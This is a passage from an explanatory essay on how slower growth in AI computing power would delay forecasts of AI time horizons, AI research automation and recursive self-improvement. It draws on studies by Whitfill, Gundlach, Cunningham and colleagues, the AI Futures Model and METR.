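(Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half the growth of fourfold a year is twofold a year.) Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes only months while computation grows as fast as it has recently. They also assume that training and experimental compute both grow in step with a company's total research computation, which gives

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research computation,

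where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If γ is constant, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the horizon. If computation stopped growing altogether, growth in the horizon would gradually fade to nothing.

They put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stayed the same. If experimental compute also grew tenfold, the horizon would be 7.7 times as long once researchers had found the better algorithms.

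### Why later milestones slip further

The forecast itself needs only a ratio of growth rates:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research computation from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then projected it using the company's 2025 forecast of its spending up to 2030, assuming that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, computation grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

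If computation grows more slowly, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. The delay would be seven years for month-long tasks at 80% reliability and two years for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

When fast growth ends partway through a forecast, later milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length later and is delayed more by the slowdown.

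OpenAI's forecast ends in 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. Much of the seven-year delay therefore depends on their own extrapolation rather than OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI's later plans imply growth of about 3.3 times a year through 2027, but this doesn't yet show whether the forecast is right, because the projected slowdown starts later.

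### A test on Llama and Qwen

The proportional rule holds only if γ is constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so differences within a family come mainly from training compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on standard tests, and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

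If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give parallel straight lines. The researchers fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those levels.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size and wasted some of its computation. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949.

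A curve that still flattened slightly fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, each further gain in horizon takes more computation than the last, so a slowdown causes longer delays. The delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Two model families are too few to determine which curve is right, but the choice of curve matters as much as the difference between 50% and 80% reliability.

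The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't check the most disputed assumption, which is about whether researchers need more experiments to improve them. Historical data don't help much either, because OpenAI's computation and its models' horizons both grew at steady rates. Steady growth in computation makes it hard to know whether algorithms improve because time passes or because experiments get larger, just as steady growth in production makes Moore's law and Wright's law hard to tell apart.

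Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case in which human researchers matter as well as experiments. They gave labour about two thirds of the weight and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computation then cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly compared with computation. AI systems that do research could add labour much faster, but the forecast excludes that possibility.

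### Horizons sped up after 2024, but did computation?

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. That implies growth 1.75 times as fast, so under the proportional rule, growth in computation should have sped up by the same factor.

In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's research computation had grown about 3.3-fold a year, almost the same rate as its models' horizons. To explain the faster trend, research computation would have had to grow about eightfold a year. But OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its research computation only about 2.7-fold in 2025, judging by its spending and the improvement in chips. The speed-up in horizons therefore needs another explanation.

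Kokotajlo suggests that the speedup came from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Companies began to expand it rapidly in 2024, when it used only a small part of their training compute. The compute used for it could grow much faster than the total until it made up most of the total. Progress should then return towards its long-run rate. He considers it less likely, though still plausible, that horizons had begun to grow faster than exponentially. Progress on other tests also sped up, including tests that nobody expects to follow such a curve, which favours the reinforcement learning explanation.

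Whether a slowdown delays a milestone can depend on which of the two doubling times is used. For example, a milestone might be eight doublings away at the end of 2025, with growth falling to a third of its rate at the start of 2029. If each doubling takes seven months before the slowdown, the slowdown delays the milestone from September 2030 to the end of 2033. If each takes four months, AI systems reach the milestone in 2028, before the slowdown begins.

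### Slower growth in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend in time horizons but ties it to effective compute instead of calendar time. In the model, software research speeds up with more coding labour, more experimental compute and better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI systems gradually supply more of the labour and the taste. Slower growth in computation therefore delays progress in this model too, but AI labour can make up for part of the loss.

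The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027 with its median settings. The version of December 2025 moved this to December 2031. The group's breakdown of the five-year change shows how much came from computation:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in computation and human staff | About 1 year |
| Experimental compute added as an input to research | About 1 year |
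| Less help from AI systems before they can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| Other settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |

A second calculation better isolates the effect of the slowdown. *AI 2027* described a "takeoff" from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then used its model to add the slower growth it expects in training compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

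The slowdown delays the start of the takeoff by roughly half a year and its end by about a year. Both delays are far shorter than seven years, partly because the takeoff begins before computation has slowed much and partly because AI systems take over the research. AI's help with designing and making chips would shorten the takeoff, but the model leaves it out.

These dates describe how the scenario would unfold at a slower pace, not the group's own forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It also changed its forecasting model so that better algorithms help only after a company has used them to train a new AI model, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower and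 more dependent on computation.

A third forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development if computation and algorithms keep improving at current rates. A slowdown from 2028 would affect the last four or five years before that date.

### How much depends on the algorithms

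If training compute now grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, then with γ at 0.454 the horizon doubles about every seven months, in line with the 2019–2025 trend. The 3.5-fold figure is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The table shows what happens if compute growth then falls to twofold a year. Going from 40-minute tasks to month-long ones takes about eight doublings.

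| What happens to algorithms | Yearly improvement | Horizon doubles every | Eight doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in computation | 3.5× | 7 months | 4.6 years |
| They slow in proportion to computation | 1.9× | 14 months | 9.3 years |
| They improve as fast as before | 3.5× | 9 months | 6.3 years |
| AI labour doubles their yearly improvement | 7× | 7 months | 4.6 years |

The same slowdown in computation growth causes a delay of almost five years in the second row and none in the last. How much a hardware forecast matters therefore depends on which row is closest to the truth.

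### Do better algorithms only work on larger computers?

Limited computation could slow algorithmic progress because researchers may need computation to discover improvements, or because the improvements may be worth much less in small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence mainly for the second explanation.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the change of basic design, made a 7.9-fold difference, less than the 21.7-fold difference found by multiplying their separate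 effects. Even with generous estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested, the total was below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with the size of the training run. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, which required a larger training run. Extrapolated to still larger runs, their results imply that switching to the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023.

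A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of that product.

Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using an old discovery on ever larger computers. A series of growing transformers of the same design appears to get 63% more efficient every year when measured against the LSTM, but shows no yearly progress when measured against an ordinary transformer. If training compute stopped growing, the apparent 63% yearly gain would disappear even if researchers kept working as well as before.

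This would make horizon growth depend on computation even without Whitfill and colleagues' assumption about experiments. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, computation grows 4.1-fold a year and the advantage over the LSTM grows 1.63-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large. They add that limited computation could also slow discovery, because a researcher with a small computer may not notice that an idea would work well on a large one.

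The largest gains in their results are extrapolations. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across about six orders of magnitude in computation. They covered innovations only up to 2023, so they left out the recent growth of reinforcement learning, and they ran no experiments on better training data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had used statistical fits to past models and reached the opposite conclusion, that gains that grow with scale were negligible. But training budgets rose over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's date from that of its budget. Controlled experiments are better suited to the question, even if small ones can't give a precise answer for large models.

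Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large training runs, and describe an extreme case in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing until *T* grows too, so even perfect researchers could not get past 100 with a fixed computer.

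They also give a reason to think that past progress may exaggerate how much a slowdown would hurt. Companies expected their computers to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones. If computation stopped growing, companies could start looking for such algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. However, nobody has yet observed a leading company in that position.

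### Can AI researchers make up for fewer chips?

Cunningham and colleagues also work out when AI systems could keep speeding up their own progress with no growth in computation or human staff. Better algorithms make a more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces still better algorithms. Progress speeds up by itself if

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1.

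They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines scores on many tests, and estimate the condition as follows:

1. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
2. Multiplying effective compute by *e* (about 2.72) raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
3. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

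Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when the evidence that AI made engineers more productive was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only one part of research effort, so the true gain per point is probably lower still. But they expect the gain per point to be rising.

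The result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates as high as tenfold a year. If research effort still grew only threefold, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9%. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

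Even below the threshold, AI labour would offset part of a slowdown in computation. How much depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. If a project needs both in fixed proportions, adding AI researchers would not speed it up without more chips to run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily one can replace the other from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their results were inconclusive.

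A METR experiment from July 2026, also described by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that AI labour on its own runs out of easy gains. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

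There is also evidence that AI systems are getting better at choosing which experiments to run. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better choices would produce more progress from the same computation. The AI Futures Model allows for this, but in its median case better choices alone aren't enough to keep up the pace, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without extra computation.

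Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of people. Companies could also run an even cheaper survey, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
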